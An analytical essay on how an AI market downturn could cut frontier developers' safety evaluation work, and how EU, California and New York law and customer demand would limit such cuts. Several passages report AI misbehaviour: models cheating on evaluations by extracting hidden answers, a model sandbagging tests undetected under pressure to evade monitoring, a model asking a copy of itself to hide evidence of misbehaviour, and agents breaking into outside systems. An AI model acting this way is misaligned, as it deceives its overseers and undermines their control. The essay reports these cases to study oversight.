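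Neither change seems to have been about saving money, but a downturn would add a financial reason to do the same. Hosting outside evaluators takes up the developer's staff time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a version without the usual restrictions, access to the model's written reasoning, a technical guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff then reviewed the report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, from sending the model questions to examining its internal workings with full background information. A company with fewer safety staff would find the first level much easier to support than the third.

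Evaluators' access has recently improved in some ways. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR argues that periodically reviewing a whole company is a more promising way to assess the risk of AI systems acting against their developers than testing one model just before release. A model that acts against its developer could do harm while it is still being trained, so a short testing period before release matters less for that risk if evaluators have good access the rest of the year. But someone planning a biological attack usually cannot use a model until it is released, so tests just before release remain important for that kind of misuse.

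### Reused results and weaker attempts

Human trials are an obvious target for savings because they take so much expert time. Anthropic already skips them for some models. The Opus 5 system card explains that the company may leave out "high-effort forms of investigation" for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was less dangerous than Mythos 5 in biology and chemistry and relied partly on what it knew about the older model.

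This is usually sensible, since repeating a trial with a weaker model would waste the participants' time. But it can be hard to tell whether a model is weaker. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and slightly better on some, so Anthropic had to rely on other evidence to rank it lower. A company looking for savings would be tempted to decide that more of its new models fell short of the frontier. A small mistake in that comparison matters more when the older model was itself close to a threshold. Anthropic said its judgement that Mythos 5 could not replace top experts in developing new weapons was "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models.

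Evaluators can also run every test but put too little effort into bringing out what a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most AI risk evaluations already tend to underestimate the worst case.

The size of the computing budget can greatly change an evaluation's result. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports giving AI agents the same cyber tasks with different budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It measured each task by how long a skilled person would need, then estimated the longest task an agent could complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about two hours at 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours at 50 million. No model could complete one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

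A developer that kept the smaller budget could honestly report that it had run every cyber test and found a two-hour limit. Coverage would look complete if measured in staff hours, but the result would badly understate what a patient attacker could do. Some tests are less sensitive to budget. On one set of healthcare questions, extra computing power stopped helping well within the usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where agents could check their own work, as they can in hacking and programming. The problem is growing because newer models make better use of large budgets than older ones.

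A smaller token budget may save very little money. AISI's analysis included 78 cyber tasks. At Claude Opus 4.1's price of $15 per million input tokens, one attempt at every task would cost about $2,900 with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and about $58,500 with 50 million. This rough calculation ignores the higher price of output tokens and any discounts. A frontier developer could easily pay the difference, but its evaluators might still struggle to get the machine time in the last week before a release.

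When a test is too weak to show whether a model is dangerous, a company can assume that it is and apply strict safeguards. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, even though it considers the evidence uncertain. This lets a small team avoid some difficult measurements, but it gets expensive if the safeguards block customers' legitimate work, and someone still has to test whether the safeguards work.

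### AI systems as evaluators

AI systems already do a lot of routine evaluation work. OpenAI uses automated attackers to look for ways around its models' safeguards, and it used an AI agent to improve the grading of a public cyber benchmark. Anthropic uses an automated audit to look for misbehaviour in its models. The model Astra found and fixed 78% of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken an experienced researcher hours or days. A model that good at debugging could save evaluators a lot of programming.

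Automated tests can still produce results that need careful checking to interpret. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, if those attempts were left out. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It judged the model's overall ability partly from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

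OpenAI had similar problems. In one biology test, early versions of its models worked out how many correct answers to expect because a label in the test software contained "single_true". Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but in at least one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and used another it remembered. OpenAI built a new test from more recent flaws to get a fairer measure.

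Checking a model is harder if it is trying to mislead its evaluators. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, though this does not show that it would do so on its own initiative. But METR reports that OpenAI had seen GPT-5.6 Sol try to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A developer that replaced human reviewers with copies of the model under test would take an unnecessary risk.

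Suppose that AI takes over 24,000 of the 60,000 hours in the invented example, and people spend 6,000 hours checking its work. The company then needs 42,000 hours of human work, exactly what its 28 remaining evaluators can supply, even with six releases. If the checking takes 12,000 hours, the company needs 48,000 hours and coverage is about 0.88. Automation could therefore make up for much of a 30% cut if the company keeps the people who can recognise a misleading result. It would help less with trials that measure what people can do with a model, since those still need people.

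### Cheaper computing power after a crash

A crash could make computing power much cheaper. AI companies can cut back on training quickly, while data centres need years of use to pay for themselves, so a slump would leave cloud companies with spare capacity. Vladimir Nesov made this argument in a comment on Remmelt's *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025). Remmelt agreed, and worried that researchers would use the cheap chips to invent more efficient kinds of AI.

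Some developers would benefit more than others from cheaper computing power. One that had signed long contracts at boom prices would have to keep paying those prices, while a rival that rented at short notice would pay the lower prices immediately. Anthropic has far more long-term commitments than most companies, but Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing power than it has ordered, and it could buy that extra capacity cheaply.

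Lower chip prices would let evaluators repeat tests and give models larger compute budgets, but they would not increase the supply of specialists such as virologists. A developer could also use the savings to train more models. If the hypothetical developer released eight models a year instead of six, it would need 80,000 hours of evaluation, and the coverage from its 28 evaluators would fall to about 0.53.

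The cost of using a given AI ability also falls quickly in normal times. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* puts the decline at between nine-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also describes it as fast. Evaluators get only part of the benefit because they have to test the newest models on longer and harder tasks, whereas attackers can wait for prices to fall. Even at the slowest of those rates, a cyber attack that needs $50,000 of computing power this year would need about $5,600 next year. An evaluator who saves money by testing only attacks that criminals can afford today could therefore miss one they will be able to afford within a year.

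## How far the law would protect safety staff and testing

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set most of the legal requirements for safety work at frontier developers. They would make it hard for a large developer to cut costs by stopping testing altogether. But none of them sets a minimum number of staff, and a company could probably dismiss many of its evaluators before it clearly broke the law.

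### What the EU requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models on the European market. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

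The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Companies that don't sign must meet the same legal duties another way.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints the part of the Code on severe risks. Management must oversee how much staff, money, information and computing power goes to the people responsible for these risks, and the amounts must be "appropriate" to the danger. Evaluators need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. They must also get "adequate" staffing, engineering support and computing power, including enough to run long tests and repeat them.

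The Code covers weak tests as well as missing ones. Evaluators have to draw out a model's abilities at least as skillfully as a likely attacker could. If criminals could use 50 million tokens on a cyber attack, a company that tested its model with 2.5 million would struggle to show that it had met this standard.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the new model is about as safe as an older one that has already passed a full assessment. In general, this means the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, and must not create a materially different danger. The second applies if the company looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a 20-day public call, and failed to appoint one. If a downturn put several evaluators out of business, more developers could use the second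 exception without breaking the Code.

The Code also offers companies a standard way to show that somebody is responsible for risk. This includes having at least one senior executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. A company that merged safety into research, as OpenAI did in July 2026, would need to give the monitoring role to someone other than the head of the merged department, or show that its own arrangement was good enough.

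Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. The report must describe the resources that evaluators received, and companies generally have to update it every six months for their most capable models. A regulator who compared two reports might notice that a team had shrunk from 40 people to 28, but the public might not, because the company has to publish only a summary.

### How the EU has enforced its rules so far

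The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third-quarter revenue, the company will take in about $50 billion in 2026, and 3% of that is $1.5 billion.

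The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also asked developers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

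The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how the two companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

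Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). For example, it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Under the Code, signatories should manage risk throughout a model's development. But if the Act does not cover such escapes, EU law would protect pre-release tests better than the staff who monitor a company's own agents.

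### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These "large frontier developers" must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

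The law turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties, but the company still decides what to promise. If its framework requires a trial with human participants before every frontier release, skipping one would be a violation. But if the company first changed the wording to "where appropriate", it could legally skip the trial, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Critics could at least object to the published change, and the company could not make materially misleading statements about what it was doing.

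The law protects individual safety employees more directly. A company can't punish staff who assess or manage critical risks for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If a laid-off employee showed that such a report contributed to the decision, the company would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. However, a company can still eliminate a whole team to save money.

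SB 53 does not list outside evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures, so an employee who told METR about a danger would have to rely on some other protection. This matters because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee AI developers and have the power to write further rules.

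| Law | Enforced by | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Full enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general, with a new office at the financial regulator | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Starts January 1, 2027 |

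The state penalties are small enough that a company might treat them as a cost of doing business. Suppose a developer saves $6 million a year by dismissing 12 evaluators who each cost it $500,000. The penalty for one violation in California would be at most a sixth of that saving. The EU's maximum fine for a company of Anthropic's size would be 250 times the saving, so a 0.4% chance of that fine would have an expected cost equal to the saving. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost more than the penalty.

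California and New York both considered stricter versions of their laws. California lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, the law firm Steptoe notes. New York dropped an audit requirement too, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. An earlier New York bill would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, according to the New York State Senate. Such records would have made it much easier to see whether a company in financial trouble had started testing less thoroughly.

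### Whether a shrinking company could escape

Today's leading developers are unlikely to escape coverage by falling below the $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic's yearly revenue would have to fall by about 99%. Even then, the company would stay covered for the rest of that year, because both states apply the threshold to the previous calendar year's revenue. They also count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a struggling developer would remain covered if a large company bought it.

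A new developer funded by investors, with very little revenue, could fall below the threshold while training a very capable model. It would still have to publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. It would also face little punishment for ignoring the remaining duties, because the main civil penalties in both states apply only to large frontier developers.

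The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue threshold. The Code lets small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies submit less detailed reports and use simpler management arrangements, but a developer with thousands of employees would have to become much smaller to qualify.

More realistically, a company in trouble could reduce its duties by releasing less. Both states require a new report only when a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A company could also train smaller models from scratch, using fewer than 10^26 operations, and these would not count as frontier models. That would usually be reasonable, since smaller models tend to be less dangerous. But training methods keep improving, so a model below the threshold in 2027 might be able to do things that only larger models can do now.

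### What the floor amounts to in staff and tests

The laws protect tests and reports much better than they protect research.

| Safety work | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Companies must use qualified, adequately staffed teams | Companies must follow their own framework and publish a summary |
| Outside evaluation | Companies must arrange it, with two exceptions | Companies must describe their approach and disclose how far outsiders took part |
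| Safeguards | Companies must add them if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable | Companies must follow their own framework |
| Incident reports | Initial report due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Risks from internal use | Part of the risk assessment, though the Act's reach is in dispute | The framework must cover them, with regular summaries to the state |
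| Number of safety staff | "Adequate" for the evaluations | No rule |
| Long-term alignment research | General encouragement, with no set amount | No rule |

A rough calculation shows how few evaluators the invented developer, which has 40 and makes six releases a year, might need to comply with the Code. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Suppose that three qualified people work on each risk for 20 business days, the period the Code gives as an example. That comes to 240 working days, or 1,920 hours, per release. Six releases would take 11,520 hours, and about eight full-time evaluators could do that work in a year.

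By that estimate, the company could dismiss four-fifths of its evaluators and still argue that it complied with the Code. The minimum would rise to about 15 evaluators if each risk had a team of six. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to design new tests and check safeguards. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so the AI Office could reasonably reject such a small team. But it would have to show that the staffing was inadequate, and a requirement for "adequate" staffing is much harder to enforce than a minimum number of staff.

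In California, the company's own framework might set a higher legal minimum. If it called for all 60,000 hours of testing in the earlier example, eight evaluators could do only about a fifth of that. The company would have to publish a weaker framework before it could legally test so little.

Some staff outside the evaluation team would also be hard to dismiss. A signatory needs a security team to protect its models, and people who can investigate a serious cyber attack and report it to the AI Office within five days. An alignment researcher studying systems that might exist in three years has no such protection. But because loss of control is one of the four named risks, companies have to test for it and reduce it in models they release. That would save some applied alignment work, though probably not the more speculative kind.

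### What platform law did for safety staff

Social media companies' experience under several years of comparable laws suggests that disclosure rules do little to stop cuts. Australia's eSafety Commissioner forced X to reveal that it had cut its trust-and-safety staff by 30%, but could not make the company rehire anyone. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, X received two extensions and, when its answers still fell short, a formal notice confirming that it had broken the rules.

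The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to have a compliance department that is independent of their operations and has enough authority and resources. Its head reports directly to the company's management body and can't be removed without that body's approval. The platforms must also publish how many people moderate content in each EU language.

X kept cutting moderators while this law applied to it. In May 2024 the European Commission demanded an explanation after X's own reports showed that it had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since the previous October, and that the team now covered 7 EU languages instead of 11. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading account badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The law required X to have a compliance department and report accurate staffing figures, but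 X could still decide how many moderators to employ.

One company is weak evidence, particularly when its owner had political reasons to moderate less. In *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (Jackson, 2025), a published discussion, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, an association of trust-and-safety professionals, said that layoffs had mostly fallen evenly across companies. The main exceptions he knew of were at Meta, where teams that studied users' experiences and worked with outside partners lost far more staff. Allen, a former Meta data scientist, took this as a sign that companies no longer wanted to look for problems.

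### When safety becomes compliance work

Regulation can also change what safety staff do. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, has described the rise of the "compliant speech platform", which runs content moderation somewhat like a bank's compliance department. Staff follow standard procedures that auditors can check and count. A company that works this way may become good at producing records but lose interest in problems that the records don't measure.

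Citron and Waldman argue in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026) that trust and safety is turning into compliance work rather than collapsing. Danielle Citron advised technology companies for years, and Ari Waldman studied from the outside how they put laws into practice. They say paperwork has replaced efforts to make products safer. Waldman told Jackson that the change would have been a problem even without the layoffs, because a single department now does what people across the company used to do together.

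Waldman compares the way companies apply a law to a game of telephone. A lawyer turns the law into a policy, a product manager turns the policy into a plan, and an engineer writes the code, so the meaning can change at every step. The same thing could happen to the EU's requirement for adequate testing. A lawyer might reduce it to "run the cyber tests for 20 business days". A manager who needed the computers for something else could then schedule the version of each test that uses the least computing power for those 20 days. The company might still not know what the model could do, even though everyone had followed their instructions.

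Jackson asked why a company should stop at compliance when it could do more. Waldman answered that companies don't always aim for the minimum. Some in-house lawyers see it as their job to protect the law's purpose, and they can achieve a lot if they have allies among managers and engineers. A downturn would make these allies harder to find, since managers would have less time and money for work that the law didn't clearly require.

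The reply to the critics is that a compliance job is at least hard to abolish. Allen pointed out that platforms were quite early to build teams that check advertisements, because many countries restrict what companies can advertise. By contrast, no law protected the teams at Meta that asked users about their bad experiences.

Both sides could be right about different jobs. Suppose a developer with 40 evaluators and ten people who prepare reports for regulators decides to cut ten jobs. It would miss a deadline within months if it cut the report writers, but it could cut ten evaluators, run shorter tests and still send every report on time. The evaluators would therefore probably lose their jobs first.

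EU rules make that choice riskier for AI developers than it was for platforms. A signatory's report must explain how it ran each important evaluation and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. An expert at the AI Office who read the report might notice that the tests were superficial. The Code therefore protects some real testing, as well as the jobs of the people who write the reports, if the AI Office has enough experts to read them.

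### How a downturn could weaken the law

Governments could delay rules, enforce them leniently or replace them. All three happened or came under discussion in 2025 and 2026, mostly while AI companies were booming, so a downturn would add to existing pressure. Companies laying people off could argue that strict rules threatened more jobs.

Lawmakers have often delayed AI rules. An EU deal in May 2026 gave member states another year, until August 2027, to set up test environments where companies can try out AI under supervision, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Office Gains Supervisory Power Over General-Purpose AI*. The EU also moved its rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, but the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) amended the start date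 to January 2027.

But the EU began enforcing its rules for the most capable models on schedule. A delay would now mean suspending rules that companies are already following, which would be politically harder than postponing a start date. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, but frontier developers have since released many newer ones.

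Gentle enforcement would be easier because it needs no new law. The European Commission calls talks with companies about technical compliance its "first tool of choice", before it uses its formal powers. Talks make sense when a company has misunderstood a rule, but in a downturn they could drag on while the company promised to restore its testing after the next funding round. The Code doesn't excuse a large company for being short of money, since it ties resources to the size of the risk. But officials may hesitate to impose a huge fine on a company close to failure.

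The AI Office may also lack the staff to be strict. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit on finishing it in 2025, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 complained that the most demanding duties still rest on what companies declare about themselves, Uuk reports. Governments short of tax revenue would find it harder to pay for more inspectors. New York has partly avoided this problem by charging large developers for its new office, but if some of them went bankrupt, the rest would each have to pay more and might lobby for a smaller office.

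The American state laws are more exposed because federal law can override them. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The administration later published a policy framework that calls for overriding state rules on AI development. DWT says the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

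An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act. SB 53 already doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The contract exception could matter more in a slump, when government contracts might replace some of a company's lost private sales.

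A federal law that replaced both state laws could be stronger or weaker. If it required independent testing, evaluators would be better protected than they are now. If Congress instead overrode the state laws and put little in their place, an American developer's duty to follow its own safety framework could disappear, though the EU's rules would still apply to models the developer sold in Europe.

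### Why the rules might tighten instead

AI incidents would continue in a downturn, and those of 2026 have already pushed governments towards stricter rules. According to Soares (2026), the EU's enforcement powers took effect days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation on its own. Within weeks, officials who had been preparing for routine paperwork were publicly discussing model recalls. Regulators would have little sympathy for a developer that cut its monitoring staff and then lost control of an agent.

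American politics has moved in a similar direction. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of worries about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys reported by the *Financial Times* and summarised by Uuk. The next Congress is therefore less likely to simply abolish the state laws. A strict federal law still isn't guaranteed, because Trump could veto one, and voters who object to a data centre near their home may not care how a company tests whether its models could help someone make bioweapons.

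Two senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, had already introduced a stricter bill in September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At the maximum rate, a single continuing violation would match California's maximum penalty after four days and cost about $91 million over a year, so a company would have little reason to break the rules to save $6 million.

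A crash could create demand for regulation, and some campaigners hope to use one to push for it. The United States tightened its rules on company accounts in 2002, after the dot-com crash and the Enron scandal, but those rules mainly protected investors. People who had lost their savings on AI shares might demand honest revenue forecasts and accurate accounts of data-centre debts. Neither would require companies to keep biologists on their evaluation teams.

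New rules would also take time. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not fine frontier developers under it until two years later. A company in financial trouble can freeze hiring within a day, so the first cuts in a downturn would probably happen under existing law.

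## Which safety work customers pay for

Where the law allows a developer to cut safety work, the developer could still lose revenue if customers switched to competitors. AI executives often suggest that customers would switch, because a safer model is also a better product. That argument is strong for some safety work and very weak for the rest.

### The case that safety sells

The best evidence comes from training with human feedback, a technique that safety researchers helped develop and that turned language models into assistants. Early models continued whatever text they received, so a question might produce more questions. With human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model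 trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year.

Customers have even more reason to pay for safety work on agents. A bank won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent sometimes ignores instructions or sends client files to the wrong person. Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said.

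A business that deploys an unreliable model may also have to pay for the model's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website's chatbot had misdescribed the airline's refund rules. The award was only about C$800, but an agent that can move money or delete records could do far more damage. Losing a customer hurts a developer more in a revenue slump, so it would have good reason to keep the staff who prevent such failures.

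But this argument covers only failures that a customer would notice and blame on the model. A model that gives a terrorist competent help with a pathogen is following its user's instructions, so better instruction-following increases that danger unless something else stops the model from helping. A model that misbehaves only when it appears to be unmonitored could also seem reliable to the companies paying for it.

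### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic has tied its reputation to safety more closely than its rivals have, so its prospectus is a useful test of how far a company will present safety as good business. On the cover, Anthropic describes its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty makes it easier for them to defend safety spending that loses money, but it does not require them to spend any particular amount.

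Anthropic disclosed that it delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*. This may be the delay that Amodei announced on November 30, or an earlier one. The company warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. It also warned that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

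Anthropic also warns about what could happen if safety work failed. Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes passages in which the company says a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they get better at concealing their objectives.

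A safety manager could cite these passages in a budget meeting, since they describe safety failures as threats to the business. But they are weak evidence that the company will pay to prevent those failures. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they include almost anything that might go wrong. Anthropic's list takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages.

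In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic wrote very little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. This focus is normal for a document aimed at investors. It also shows the limits of the commercial argument for safety work, because harm to outsiders matters to shareholders only when it also hurts the company.

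Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. He also took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally postponed its next training run. A company selling shares has a reason to say little about expensive plans, so Anthropic's managers may care more about safety than the prospectus suggests.

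### Safety work ranked by its tie to revenue

Customers have a direct interest in some parts of the frontier safety function and almost none in others.

| Safety work | Product or customer link | Tie to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and instruction-following | Customers notice quickly when a model ignores them | Very strong |
| Misuse safeguards | They let a developer sell a powerful model widely, and help to stop rivals copying it | Strong, but they also cost sales |
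| Agent monitoring | Businesses want to know what their agents have done | Strong for customers' agents, weaker for internal ones |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | A new model may have to wait for the results | Moderate |
| Research on deceptive models | It can help to explain why a current model hid a mistake | Weak |
| Published research | It supports marketing and sometimes leads to product changes | Weak |

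Some of the people who make Claude reliable also study its risks. According to *Alignment*, Anthropic's page about its alignment team, the team's researchers train Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and design its persona. Closing the team would therefore damage the next product. But a manager could keep the people who train Claude and dismiss those who study dangers that have not yet appeared.

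Misuse safeguards both reduce and protect revenue. Anthropic received 5% to 7% of its revenue from customers who were breaking its rules, and it would lose that money by catching them sooner. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that some outside experts believe much of it came from distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Banning a distiller loses the company a large customer but may prevent a cheap imitation of its product. Even in a downturn, the company would therefore have a commercial reason to keep the staff who look for distillers, and their tools could probably help catch other abusers.

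Filters that block requests about biological weapons have less commercial value. They protect the company's reputation and make a wide release easier to justify, but they can also frustrate legitimate biology laboratories. Research can make them cheaper to test. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around these filters, aiming to match or beat what hundreds of participants had found together in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result. A developer short of money could use such a system to pay fewer outsiders.

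Monitoring has a less obvious buyer when the agents run on a developer's own systems than when they belong to a customer. Anthropic has begun to measure how well it can oversee its internal agents and intervene in what they do. It publishes the figures for the public, governments and outside evaluators, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Customers would benefit indirectly if better monitoring prevented a break-in or kept a flaw out of the next model, and Anthropic could reuse some of the tools in its products.

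Dangerous-capability evaluations have a similar audience. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the team's work as producing evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. The team's knowledge of hacking has led to at least one service, which finds vulnerabilities in open-source software for projects that opt in. There is no obvious equivalent service that a business would buy for tests of whether a novice could grow a pathogen.

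Evaluations affect revenue when they delay a release. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If a new model would raise revenue by 5%, each week spent waiting for test results would cost about $65 million in sales, far more than the evaluators' pay. That's a good reason to employ enough evaluators to finish quickly, but unfortunately also a reason to shorten the tests.

Research on models that might deceive their developers is relevant to products only when it helps with today's models. Customers care if an agent claims to have finished a job that it abandoned, but none seem to be paying for research on whether a much more capable system would hide its goals for months.

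Published research has some marketing value. In an information sheet on safety and security, Anthropic tells businesses that its research teams help keep AI "a reliable and beneficial tool for enterprises". Some findings also affect the product. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes how a team that studies AI's effects on people uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour. But rivals can read the papers for free, so the company that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit. A company in trouble could also dismiss the researchers and keep their old papers on its website as marketing.

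### Whether buyers act on safety

Public evidence suggests buyers care a lot about whether AI works and what it costs, and much less about frontier safety. Better evidence would be contracts that required particular tests, or customers who left because a developer had dropped them, but large companies seldom publish such terms.

Cost was customers' main complaint in mid-2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive". The survey measured savings, not how companies would trade safety against price. Still, a buyer disappointed with the savings will probably ask for a discount before asking for more biological evaluations. Axios also reports that Anthropic's larger Fortune 500 customers spent less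 than 0.1% of their total expenses on the company in the third quarter, so price may matter less to the biggest buyers than the complaints suggest.

Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, names "costs and trust" as measures that matter to business customers and expects investor pressure to make both harder to deliver. "Trust" could mean several things. A hospital might want a supplier to keep patient records private and warn it before changing prices, and the supplier could do both without studying deceptive models.

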